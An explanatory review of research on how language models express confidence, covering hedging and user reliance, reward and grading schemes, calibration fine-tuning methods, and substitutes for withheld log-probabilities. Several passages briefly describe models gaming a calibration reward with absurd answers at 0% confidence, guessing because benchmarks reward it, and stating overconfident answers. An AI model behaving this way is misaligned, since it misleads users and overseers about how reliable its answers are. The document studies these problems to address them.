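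Zhou and colleagues tested how the wording of an answer affects whether people rely on it. Participants played a game with an AI agent called Marvin, which answered questions about the capitals of little-known countries. For each question, they could rely on Marvin or say that they would look it up later. In the first version, 25 people saw only the opening words of each reply. They relied on Marvin about 90% of the time after a phrase of certainty, about 10% of the time after a hedge, and nearly 90% of the time after a plain statement. Since models seldom hedge without being asked, most of their errors are worded in a way that people treat as certain.

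In the other versions, three new groups of 25 people played 50 rounds and found out after each one whether they had chosen well. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and kept the same score if they looked the answer up.

| Marvin's wording in the first 20 rounds | Good decisions while the wording was unreliable | Good decisions once it was reliable |
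|---|---|---|
| Always matched the answer | – | 97% |
| Five wrong answers with phrases of certainty | 76% | 86% |
| Five right answers with hedges | 66% | 98% |

People's decisions recovered completely after Marvin had hedged too much, but not after it had been overconfident. Participants who had seen five confident errors still made worse decisions in the last 30 rounds, when the wording was always reliable. They also began to rely slightly more on hedged answers, even though all of those were wrong. The groups were small, and the researchers had dropped the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to exclude careless ones, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Real assistants are also less consistent than the reliable Marvin, whose hedged answers were always wrong and whose confident ones were always right.

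### Whether preference training penalizes hedges

Language models may use too few hedges because people mark hedges down when they compare replies, and developers then train models on those comparisons. Zhou and colleagues compared three models from the GPT-3 family. The base model and the version trained on instructions used more hedges than phrases of certainty, while the version trained with human feedback used more phrases of certainty than hedges. They found the same reversal between the base and chat versions of LLaMA-2.

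They then examined an open reward model, a program that learns from human comparisons how to score a language model's replies during training. On average, it scored plain statements about capital cities at 4.03, statements with a phrase of certainty at 0.82 and hedged ones at −1.86. A language model trained to raise these scores would soon learn to leave out hedges and, to a lesser extent, phrases of certainty.

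The human comparisons used to train the reward model show a much smaller effect. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the replies that people rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Phrases of certainty appeared in 2.95% and 2.72%, so rejected replies had slightly more of both. In direct comparisons, people preferred hedged text 9% less often than plain text and 8% less often than text with a phrase of certainty. Zhou and colleagues conclude that people are biased against uncertainty, but hedged replies may also have been worse on average. If a model hedges more when it lacks the answer, people who prefer better answers will reject hedged replies more often.

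Preference training can't explain the whole mismatch between wording and confidence. *MetaFaith* reports results for Tulu 3 8B, an open model, after each of three successive training stages. Without instructions to hedge, the model's average cMFG was 0.40 after training on example dialogues, 0.40 after preference training and 0.38 after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Its wording already matched its intrinsic confidence poorly before preference training.

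## Training a model to say how sure it is

Developers don't usually reward a model for stating the right confidence, so it is not surprising that the numbers and hedges people get by prompting are unreliable. Since 2024, several research groups have trained small open models to state their confidence more accurately. Their calibration improved a great deal on questions like those used in training and less on other questions.

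### What ordinary grading rewards

Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade models for encouraging them to guess. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a one-in-ten chance of guessing correctly, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and admitting ignorance earns nothing. Of ten popular benchmarks they checked, nine give no credit for "I don't know". A developer who chooses models by these scores will prefer one that always guesses to an equally knowledgeable one that doesn't. Adding more hallucination tests won't change this while the main benchmarks still reward guessing.

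Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, so that guessing raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. The deduction is 9 points for a target of 0.9 and 3 points for 0.75, although they list the second as 2.

One objection is that this explains why models guess, but not why they guess without saying they are unsure. A grader who looks only for the final answer gives full marks to "Canberra, but I'm only 40% sure", so right-or-wrong grading doesn't have to punish stated doubt. Developers could keep the existing tests and separately train models to state their confidence. Kalai and colleagues also offer a proof and a survey of benchmarks, but no experiment showing that new grading changes a model's behaviour. Deducting marks for errors only helps if the model can tell which of its answers are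 likely to be wrong.

### Why researchers use squared error

Suppose an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states a confidence of c. The squared-error penalty is (1 − c)² if the answer is right and c² if it is wrong, so the expected penalty is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on c, and (c − p)² is zero only when c = p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. With p = 0.6, the expected penalty is 0.24 for a stated confidence of 0.6, 0.33 for 0.9 and 0.40 for 1. A penalty equal to the absolute difference between confidence and outcome would not work, because its expected value for the same p is 0.6(1 − c) + 0.4c, or 0.6 − 0.2c, which is lowest at c = 1.

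This training requires only a label marking each answer right or wrong, not the probability p that the answer is right, because the labels average out to p over many similar cases.

But if this penalty is the whole reward, a model can cheat by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence, which costs nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, prevent this by adding a point for a right answer:

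reward = y − (c − y)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model states c = p, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p), or p², so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. They point out that the logarithmic penalty lacks this property. With p = 0.5, an honest answer would earn 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0.

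### Fine-tuning the confidence tokens

The simplest method applies squared error directly to the tokens in which the model writes its confidence. In *ConfTuner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) have a model answer a question and continue to the point where it would write a percentage. They read the model's probability qᵢ for each number i from 0 to 100, rescale these probabilities to sum to one, and compute

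loss = Σ qᵢ (y − i/100)²

Suppose the answer is wrong and the model gives the confidence score "90" a probability of 0.8 and "30" a probability of 0.2. The loss is 0.8 × 0.81 + 0.2 × 0.09, or 0.67, and moving probability from "90" to "30" lowers it. The expected loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the score closest to p, the probability that the answer is correct.

They trained three models on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and tested them on HotpotQA and four other datasets covering trivia, school maths, implicit reasoning and popular misconceptions. The table shows calibration error (ECE) before and after training.

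| Model | HotpotQA | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.480 → 0.041 | 0.226 → 0.125 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.677 → 0.103 | 0.380 → 0.210 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.631 → 0.421 | 0.315 → 0.254 |

Calibration improved for all three models, but Qwen2.5-7B was still badly overconfident, even on the dataset it had trained on. A training method that works on one model therefore needs to be tested again on the next. The training also carried over from percentages to words, which the models had not practised. When they rated their confidence as "high", "medium" or "low", they ranked answers slightly less well than with percentages, but still better than the comparison models did.

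### Reinforcement learning with a calibration reward

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many responses and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The model reasoned about each question, gave an answer, analysed its uncertainty and stated how confident it was. The questions came from HotpotQA and included supporting paragraphs. The researchers removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. They compared the trained model with one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only right answers.

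| Training and score | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Six other datasets: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, stated confidence | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary, answer-token probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary, separate trained classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
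| Calibration reward, stated confidence | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The calibration reward lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one percentage point. Stated confidence ranked answers there almost as well as token probability did, and ranked them better on the other datasets. This is the most direct evidence that training can teach a model to state the information in its token probabilities, but the comparison somewhat favors stated confidence. The token probabilities come from the model with ordinary training, so the two scores apply to different answers. Those probabilities are also inflated, as is usual after a chain of reasoning.

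The ECE of 0.03 on HotpotQA is less impressive than it looks, because a model that stated 62% every time would have an ECE near zero. That model's Brier score would be 0.235, compared with 0.21 for the trained model. Some of this improvement may come from noticing that a paragraph is missing rather than noticing a gap in what the model has learned. On the other datasets, the trained model's confidences in contradictory answers tended to add up to more than 100%.

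The reward mattered more than the written analysis. When the researchers told the model trained with the reward to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09. When they asked the model with ordinary training to write the analysis, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

In a second experiment, on maths problems, they first fine-tuned the model on 500 examples with analyses of uncertainty written by DeepSeek-R1. This raised the final AUROC on maths from 0.67 to 0.78. But accuracy on non-maths datasets fell from 50.9% to 43.8%, below the original model's 47.8%.

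### When a model only ever says "95%"

Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence values that the model tries, and Wang and colleagues found that reasoning models rarely state low ones. If a model says "20%" once in 200 responses and training draws eight responses per question, "20%" comes up on only about one question in 25. Wang and colleagues prove that training pushes the model towards or away from a value in proportion to how often the model uses it, so rare values stay rare. After they trained Qwen3-8B with the calibration reward, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of maths problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

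Their solution, CalibSFT, is a round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. For each question, they sample 50 responses and give each one a target confidence halfway between the share that were right and its own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 20 of the 50 are right, the target is 0.70 for each right response and 0.20 for each wrong one, and the average target is still 0.40. They pick equal numbers of responses for each target value, since 61% of the targets would otherwise be exactly 0 or 1. The model learns the confidence from all the selected responses but the reasoning only from the right ones, so it isn't trained to imitate mistakes.

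They tested Qwen3-8B on eight maths datasets, which resemble the training data, and eight general ones, which don't.

| Training | Maths: accuracy | AUROC | ECE | General: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.719 | 0.344 | 45.4% | 0.657 | 0.469 |
| CalibSFT only | 58.5% | 0.799 | 0.142 | 46.4% | 0.612 | 0.255 |
| Calibration reward only | 65.3% | 0.824 | 0.145 | 44.0% | 0.694 | 0.312 |
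| Both | 67.2% | 0.863 | 0.086 | 45.7% | 0.713 | 0.182 |

On the general datasets, fine-tuning alone made the model better calibrated but worse at ranking its answers. Adding CalibSFT before reinforcement learning improved both ECE and AUROC on both groups of datasets, and did the same with four other reward schemes. It also avoided the loss of accuracy that Damani and colleagues saw after their fine-tuning, perhaps because the model learned from its own responses instead of another model's.

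Part of the explanation doesn't fit the results well. Wang and colleagues report that AUROC didn't improve while they trained with the calibration reward alone, yet in their final tests the trained model's AUROC on maths was 0.10 higher than the original model's. Concentrated confidence values seem to limit what reinforcement learning can achieve, but they don't prevent improvement altogether.

Words carried less information than numbers even after this training. The full method's AUROC was 0.796 on maths and 0.677 on the general datasets with the labels "low", "medium" and "high", compared with 0.863 and 0.713 with percentages. Some loss is unavoidable because three labels leave many answers tied.

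Fine-tuning results can also depend on small choices. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) trained Gemma 3 4B on targets based on how many of ten sampled answers were right. The preregistered version failed, but a later version that removed a filter on the training data succeeded strongly. That result needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it.

### A score at the end or a marker along the way

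A confidence score at the end can't show which step of the reasoning was doubtful. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compares such a score with a marker reading "uncertain" that the model writes while it is still reasoning.

For the final score, they use a reward of 2c − c² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, which is equivalent to the reward Damani and colleagues use. On five sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers with a stated confidence above 0.5 fell from 88.5% to 3.2%, ECE fell from 0.357 to 0.036, and exact-match accuracy rose from 24.5% to 27.4%. These questions were hard for the model, so a habit of stating low confidence would explain much of the drop in confident wrong answers. That habit alone doesn't explain the result of a related test, where the trained model was right 35.8% of the time and had a Brier score of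 0.166, compared with 0.230 for stating 35.8% every time.

The reward for the marker has four levels:

| | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 5 | 3.5 |
| Wrong answer | −2 | 0 |

If the chance of being right is p, the expected reward is 7p − 2 without the marker and 3.5p with it. The marker raises the expected reward when p is below 0.57, so it in effect reports whether confidence is above or below that threshold. A developer could lower the threshold to get fewer false alarms by changing the four reward values.

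After training, 58.7% of wrong answers came with a marker, up from 38.0% when the researchers only asked the model for one. Accuracy over six datasets rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but the model probably didn't know more or reason better. The grader read only the final answer line, and the share of responses with one rose from 58.9% to 99.9%. If responses without that line counted as wrong, accuracy among the rest was about 30% before training and 28.5% after.

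Guo and colleagues also used each signal to decide when to look up documents. Using the final score produced 41.6% exact answers with searches on 48% of questions, while using the marker produced 40.9% with searches on 61%. But every method in this test finished an answer before searching, so the marker could not benefit from appearing earlier.

Training a model to state only a final confidence score may still affect its reasoning. *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* found that models fine-tuned only on confidence labels wrote longer answers with more self-checking when their confidence was low. *RL-ARC* (2026) starts from the same squared-error reward and also uses confidence that the model states during its reasoning.

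### Training hedges in long answers

A paragraph contains many claims, so a single confidence score at the end isn't enough. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B to state its confidence in individual claims, using phrases such as "I estimate a 30% chance" or "I am certain".

Llama first wrote many paragraphs on the same topic. Another language model merged these into one paragraph that stated how confident to be in each claim, based on how often it appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs named one band as the answer and 5% named another, the merged paragraph would give those percentages. Llama then learned to write such paragraphs directly. At this stage, as with semantic entropy, confidence comes from agreement among samples, so a falsehood that the model repeats in every paragraph becomes a confident claim.

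The second stage can correct some of these errors because it uses the real answers. A program acting as the reader takes the paragraph and a related trivia question, then assigns a probability to each possible answer. The reward is the logarithm of the probability assigned to the right answer. If the paragraph leads the reader to give one answer 60% and another 30%, the reward is −0.51 when the first is right and −1.20 when the second is. The logarithm is safe here because the reader divides its probability among competing answers, so a deliberately wrong paragraph would leave little for the right answer and earn a very low reward.

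Band and colleagues compared this model with one trained only to be accurate. Readers given the hedged paragraphs made forecasts that were much better calibrated and about as accurate, whether the readers were people or a language model. With simulated readers, calibration also improved on science and biomedical questions. In biographies, which the model had not been trained to write, individual claims were both better calibrated and more accurate. The researchers think the hedging models made vaguer claims, which are easier to get right, so the higher accuracy doesn't mean the biographies were more informative.

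The human readers were told to ignore what they already knew. That is a reasonable way to test the text, but ordinary readers will mix a stated 30% with their own beliefs.

### A signal inside the model or a sense of which questions are hard

Two explanations fit these gains. Training may connect the model's stated confidence to a signal it already has, such as the spread of its probabilities. Or it may teach the model which kinds of question it tends to get wrong, which an outsider could also learn from graded answers. In the second case, the gains would shrink on kinds of question that were not in the training data.

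Guo and colleagues favour the first explanation for their final score. Training changed the probabilities mainly at the confidence digit, and hardly changed the structure of the model's internal representations there. A detector that read the untrained model's internal states also caught 86% of its wrong answers while flagging 70% of all answers. But the model's internal states could represent the difficulty of the question, so neither finding establishes which explanation is right.

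A better test is to train a second model on the same graded answers. If a model has private information about what it knows, it should predict its own success better than the second model can. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Generalized Correctness Models*, using Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Given only the question, Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. This comparison is weaker than it looks because Llama gets 78.3% of MMLU right, so always predicting success would do about as well.

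Their other results are more convincing. When the two models could also see the responses, Qwen, which is better at MMLU, judged Llama's answers more accurately than Llama did. Qwen3-8B trained on the graded answers of eight models together predicted errors by Llama 3.1 8B with an AUROC of 0.890, compared with 0.857 for a version trained only on Llama's answers. Much of the skill therefore carries over between models. The earlier tests of P(IK) by Kadavath and colleagues also found at most a small advantage for a model predicting its own success.

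Studies of whether models can predict their own behaviour, rather than their correctness, also found little private information about themselves. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), two small models predicted their own behaviour no better than a model trained on the same data about them. In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), a simple classifier that saw only the input text in numerical form predicted the models' behaviour as well as the models did.

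*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) offers some evidence on the other side. It estimates confidence from a record of the model's past attempts. This estimate was better than stated confidence at ranking right attempts above wrong ones, by 0.08, and by 0.05 when the researchers held the difficulty of the question constant. Another model's record didn't supply this extra information. Some questions are evidently harder for one model than for others, but the information came from graded attempts, not from inside the model.

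### What trained confidence follows on unfamiliar questions

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, separated the two explanations with questions that a model consistently gets wrong. They trained ten small models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the right option. They then compared the prediction with that probability and with the model's consistency, 1 − H / ln M, which is Gabriel and Wang's confidence score applied to the M answer options instead of 100 tokens. If a model gives a wrong option a probability of 0.97 and each of the three others 0.01, its chance of being right is 0.01 but its consistency is 0.88. In this case, a model that has learned where it fails should predict a low number, while one that bases its prediction on its own entropy should predict a high one.

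Whether a model's confidence predictions followed its accuracy or its consistency depended on how close the test questions were to the training data. When Qwen3.5-9B was trained and tested on different kinds of arithmetic, its predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical questions, where the test topics differed more from the training topics, the correlation was 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. The model gave high confidence to many medical questions on which it reliably chose a wrong option. Predictions from models trained on arithmetic also switched to following consistency when the models were tested on science and medicine.

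Both explanations are therefore partly right. Near the training data, a model learns from its graded answers where it fails, including where it is confidently wrong. On less familiar topics, its stated confidence mostly reflects the spread of its probabilities, so it also misses errors made with low entropy. Training can teach the model to express in words the uncertainty in its probabilities, but on unfamiliar topics it adds little beyond that.

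The study does not settle whether the models read their own entropy. Yax and colleagues did not check whether a different model could predict a model's consistency equally well. If it could, the wording of the question might be enough to predict it. They also tested only small models that answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning first.

A trained model will probably lose some of its calibration on a team's own questions. With CalibSFT and the calibration reward together, ECE was 0.086 on maths and 0.182 on the general datasets. Xiao and colleagues' predictor also lost calibration on a new dataset, but they could restore it by adjusting its scores with about 5% of the graded answers from that dataset. This adjustment corrects scores that are too high or too low overall, but it doesn't reveal which confident answers are wrong.

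## Working with providers that withhold log-probabilities

Users of many of the newest commercial models can't see token probabilities. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer describes losing access to log-probabilities after moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini. The developer's team had used them to measure confidence in answers based on retrieved documents. A team in that position can sample more answers, use probabilities from another model or, with some providers, recover part of the missing information through other settings.

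### Who returns log-probabilities

OpenAI's general reference, *Create chat completion*, still describes a setting that returns up to 20 alternatives per token, but adds that support differs by model. *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the setting unless they turn reasoning off, which two of the models don't allow. *Using GPT-6.2* tells them to remove it altogether. Anthropic's guide for developers who connect to Claude through OpenAI's software lists the setting as ignored.

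For other models, the best evidence comes from people who tried to get log-probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) found that 23% of the endpoints it could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models from over 60 providers, returned them. An endpoint here is one model served by one provider. OpenAI's users compared results for several GPT-5 models in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*. A developer, J_Kvt, asked about Gemini on Google's developer forum in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*. For xAI's Grok, the most recent information is a compatibility table from Amux, which runs a gateway to other firms' models.

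| Models | What they return | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Nothing | OpenAI, November 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Nothing | OpenAI, 2026 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Log-probabilities, but only with reasoning off | OpenAI, 2026 |
| GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.3-codex and 5.4, reasoning off | The log-probability of the written token; alternatives often fail | Users' tests, spring 2026 |
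| Gemini 3.x | Nothing | Reply to J_Kvt, August 2026 |
| Claude | Nothing | Anthropic, September 2025 |
| Grok | 5 to 20 alternatives in 2025, apparently nothing since | Chauvin and colleagues; Amux |
| GPT-4.1; DeepSeek, Llama, Qwen and other open models | 5 to 20 alternatives, depending on the host | Chauvin and colleagues, 2025 |

Open models are the safest choice for a team that needs log-probabilities, because a team that runs the model itself can read all of them. The provider of a closed model can suddenly remove access. Google introduced log-probabilities for Gemini in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). Users later reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests which had worked the day before now failed, and the reply to J_Kvt confirmed that this was intended. That reply predates Gemini 4, so developers can send that model a test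 request to see whether it returns log-probabilities.

The test should check that the reply contains log-probabilities, because some requests fail without an error. Claude ignores the setting that requests them, Grok reportedly accepts it but returns no values, and several GPT-5 models also accepted it and returned none when the request lacked a second setting. A program that sums entropy over an empty list gets zero, which looks like complete certainty.

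A single log-probability per token is still useful, but it isn't enough to compute entropy. A program that treats all other possible tokens as one alternative would compute the same entropy whether the generated token had a probability of 0.1 or 0.9. Averaging the log-probabilities instead avoids this mistake.

In these sources, neither OpenAI nor Google explains why it withholds log-probabilities. OpenAI's error message says only that reasoning models don't support them, and the reply to J_Kvt says only that Gemini is working as intended. Ellis, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* that providers may be reacting to research that used such outputs to work out proprietary details of their models. This is an inference, though a plausible one, since Chauvin and colleagues also mention such leaks. Providers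 may also see little value in log-probabilities for reasoning models, whose final answers nearly always get a high probability once the reasoning is written.

### How much accuracy is lost

Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, measured how useful entropy is to someone who can check only some of a model's answers. They put 200 questions to four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Half of the questions had known answers. The other half were about invented people, events and citations, or about things no model could know, such as the future, so the right response was to decline.

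Without any checking, 75.8% of the 800 responses were right. Mason and Anand then calculated what the accuracy would be if someone checked 10%, 20% or 30% of the responses and replaced the fabrications with a refusal. The table adds random checking for comparison. The figures in brackets, worked out from the accuracies, are the share of all errors that each method caught.

| How the checked responses were chosen | 10% checked | 20% checked | 30% checked |
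|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 78.2% (10%) | 80.6% (20%) | 83.1% (30%) |
| By length | 79.2% (14%) | 82.8% (29%) | 87.6% (49%) |
| By token entropy | 81.7% (24%) | 86.7% (45%) | 90.2% (60%) |
| By entropy, with a lookup for citations | 81.1% (22%) | 87.7% (49%) | 91.8% (66%) |

At 30%, entropy beats length by only 2.6 points of accuracy, but it catches 60% of the errors, compared with 49% for length. The comparison probably favours entropy, because Mason and Anand balanced the test set so that right and wrong responses to the same kind of question had similar lengths, which removes some of the information that length normally carries. They also didn't include repeated sampling, the strongest method that needs only text.

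The paper reports an AUC of 0.757 for how well entropy separated questions that have answers from questions that don't. This isn't comparable with most AUROCs for error detection, because it doesn't take into account whether the model responded correctly. For example, a model that declines to describe an invented disease counts the same as one that makes up its symptoms. Fabrications also have high entropy according to one figure caption and low entropy according to another, so a team that adopts the method should check on its own data which end of the scale contains the errors.

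Citations were an exception to the general pattern. The models wrote invented citations with lower entropy than real ones, so entropy was more likely to flag the real ones. According to Mason and Anand, this is because a model can easily continue a familiar format such as "Smith et al., 2024", while a real reference requires specific details that it may have learned only partly. Looking citations up in a catalogue solves this problem and requires no log-probabilities. Adding the lookup raised accuracy at the two larger checking budgets but lowered it slightly at the smallest.

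The models tended to report more confidence in wrong responses than in right ones, with AUCs between 0.28 and 0.36, which is worse than chance. Most other studies have found stated confidence to be weak but better than chance, and the mix of questions may explain the difference. At most half of the responses could be right answers to answerable questions, so at least 34% of all right responses must have been to questions with no answer. Suppose the models reported low confidence whenever they declined to answer, and their confidence was uninformative otherwise. The AUC would then be 0.66 × 0.5 = 0.33, which is within the reported range if the self-reports come from a similar mix of questions. A user who wants to know whether to trust an actual answer should leave refusals out of the calculation.

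Another comparison suggests that losing log-probabilities does less harm than this. In Tao and colleagues' results for the open model gpt-oss-120b, the average AUROC across three factual datasets is 0.747 for perplexity, 0.745 for sampling several answers and 0.728 for stated confidence. For short factual questions, methods that use only the text can therefore perform almost as well as those that use token probabilities, although sampling takes much more compute.

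### Whether text alone can ever be enough

Mason and Anand prove several results which, they say, show that someone who sees only a model's text can't reliably distinguish honest answers from plausible inventions. A computer has checked the proofs, so the remaining question is whether the assumptions fit real models.

The first result concerns questions such as "What did Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study conclude about mitochondrial decay?" An honest model should almost always describe the study if it exists and almost always decline to answer if it doesn't. But the model receives the same question in both cases, so its probability of giving each response is the same in both. If honesty requires a probability of at least 0.9 for each response, the two probabilities must total at least 1.8, which is impossible because they can't total more than 1.

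This argument counts equally against entropy. A model that behaves identically in both worlds also has identical token probabilities, so publishing them wouldn't reveal which world it is in. In practice, if the study exists, the model may have been trained on text about it and would then respond differently. The result therefore applies only to facts that had no effect on the model, and checking those requires an outside source.

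The second result is that when reviewers can't practically check a claim during training, they give it the same reward whether it is true or invented, so the reward can't teach the model to tell the difference. But the model still learns from claims that reviewers can check. Models trained with calibration rewards on graded answers also improved on other kinds of question, though by less.

The third result is that adding judges doesn't help if each one sees only what the previous one passed on. The proof explicitly assumes that no judge can ask the model anything else, and repeated sampling breaks this assumption. When DeepSeek-V3 gave Kalai and colleagues three different dates for the same birthday, the text alone showed that it didn't know the date. With enough samples, a user can estimate the probability of each answer as precisely as they like.

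Mason and Anand accept that comparing samples is the most sophisticated text-based method, but object that a model could learn to defeat it. A model trained to repeat the same made-up answer every time would pass the comparison, but it would also have low entropy, so log-probabilities wouldn't expose it either. The impossibility results are a good argument against trusting a single reply, but they don't rule out repeated sampling.

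They also conclude that if a provider releases only text, no one else can verify its model's honesty. Users can partly verify this by sampling answers and looking up facts, though the provider could do it with much less work because it has already computed the probabilities.

### Whether training can separate entropy from correctness

Mason and Anand prefer entropy to text because they believe entropy is hard to fake. A model can learn to sound confident, but they claim that under standard training it can't change its entropy without also changing how often it is right.

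*Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) gives a simulated counterexample in which a model's entropy changes but its accuracy doesn't. Each question has a number u between −1 and 1, and the right answer is "yes" with probability σ(2u), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The model gives "yes" a probability of σ(Au). It is perfectly calibrated at A = 2, and a larger A makes it overconfident. For a question with u = 0.5, the true probability of "yes" is 0.73. Raising A from 2 to 12 moves the model's probability from 0.73 to 0.998 and its entropy from 0.58 to 0.02. The more probable answer to each question stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

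In this simulation, the order of the questions by entropy also stays the same, so a user would only need a new threshold. But training could sharpen the probabilities on some topics more than on others. Suppose a model assigns 60% probability to its answer to a history question and 90% to its answer to a science question, and further training raises the first to 99% without changing the second. Both answers stay the same, but the history answer now has the lower entropy, so it looks safer than the science answer.

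When ordinary post-training rewards only right answers, it already tends to weaken the link between token entropy and what a model does not know. The invented citations in Mason and Anand's tests had low entropy. Mason and Anand leave open whether someone could deliberately train a model to break the link. They also point out that models trained to decline do so with low entropy, so entropy does not distinguish a confident refusal from a known fact.

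### Sampling more answers

The substitutes differ in how much extra work they require and in what they measure.

| Substitute | Extra work per answer | What it gives | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for a probability | A few more tokens | A number, usually too high | 0.71–0.74 (gpt-oss-120b) |
| Sampling more answers | Often ten full answers | The share that agree | 0.68–0.78 (gpt-oss-120b) |
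| Scoring the text with an open model | One pass of a small model | How likely another model finds the answer | 0.72 (trained detector, ten kinds of task) |
| A yes-or-no question with a bias | One very short reply | Whether P(True) is above a chosen threshold | Not tested for finding errors |

If a model would give an answer with probability p, the share of n samples that contain it has a standard error of

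√(p(1 − p)/n)

If a model gives an answer with probability 0.7, the standard error of the estimated probability is 0.14 with 10 samples and 0.05 with 100. A user who draws ten samples can easily see between five and nine of them give that answer. Halving the error takes four times as many samples, so accurate estimates are expensive.

Ranking answers takes fewer samples. Suppose a model gives its main answer 90% of the time on one question and 60% of the time on another. With ten samples each, the first question shows more agreement 92% of the time and ties with the second 6% of the time. If the rates are 70% and 60%, ten samples rank them correctly only about two times in three, counting ties as half. Ten samples are enough to find the answers a model is clearly unsure of, but not to separate answers with similar probabilities.

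The price also depends on the provider. In its general reference, OpenAI allows up to 128 replies per request and charges for all the tokens they contain. Anthropic allowed only one reply per request in September 2025. With a 2,000-token prompt and 50-token answers, ten separate requests process 20,500 tokens, while a single request for ten replies processes 2,500. Providers that store repeated prompts charge less for them, which reduces the difference in price. A reasoning model also has to generate a separate chain of reasoning for each sample, but the samples then reflect uncertainty that the final answer's log-probability would miss.

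Users can't always choose the sampling settings. The GPT-6.2 models don't accept a temperature, and Anthropic limited it to 1. One user in the thread on GPT-5.2 reported that some GPT-5 models always dropped the least likely 2% of tokens, which would make samples agree slightly more often than the model's full probabilities imply. This does little harm if a team chooses its threshold from samples drawn with the same settings.

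### Borrowing another model's probabilities

A team can also run a small open model alongside the closed one. The team can give the open model the question and measure the entropy of its answer, or give it the closed model's answer and read the probability of each token. The second method is faster because the open model doesn't have to generate any text. It also scores the text the user will see.

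Mason and Anand provide some evidence on how far different models are uncertain about the same questions. Across their four small models, the rank correlation between entropies averaged 0.762. Among larger and more varied models accessed through a hosting service, including DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion parameters, it was only 0.36. They suggest the correlation fell because the models were more varied and the service returned only the top five log-probabilities.

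Even the higher figure is weaker evidence than it appears that one model's entropy can replace another's. Half of the questions had no answer, so the models could agree simply because all of them had higher entropy on one half than on the other. A better test would be the correlation among ordinary factual questions alone.

Shapiro and colleagues' detector comes closest to directly testing log-probabilities taken from another model. Its AUROC of 0.72 shows that they contain useful information, though some of the detector's performance comes from training on labelled examples.

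The main weakness is that the open model usually has less knowledge than the closed one. Suppose the closed model answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly, and the open model is uncertain about 40 of the 100. Even if those 40 include all ten errors, three out of four warnings are false alarms. The warnings still help in deciding which answers to check, since 25% of the flagged answers are wrong, compared with 10% of all answers, but they are a poor reason to withhold an answer. The method also misses falsehoods that both models learned from similar training text.

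### One yes-or-no question at a time

Some providers that hide log-probabilities let users influence them through a setting called logit bias, which adds a constant to the model's score for a token the user chooses before the model picks its next token. Plaud and colleagues use this setting to test whether a hidden probability is above a threshold, in a paper first posted as *Single-Query Black-Box Calibration Auditing via Logit Bias*.

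The method works on questions that the model answers with one of two tokens, such as "yes" and "no". To test whether the probability of "yes" is at least t, the user adds

b = −ln(t / (1 − t))

to the score for "yes" and has the model pick the token with the higher score. For t = 0.8, b is −1.39. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, the score for "yes" is normally 2.20 above the score for "no". After the bias it is still 0.81 above, so the model answers "yes". At a probability of 0.7, the lead of 0.85 becomes a deficit of 0.54, and the answer changes to "no".

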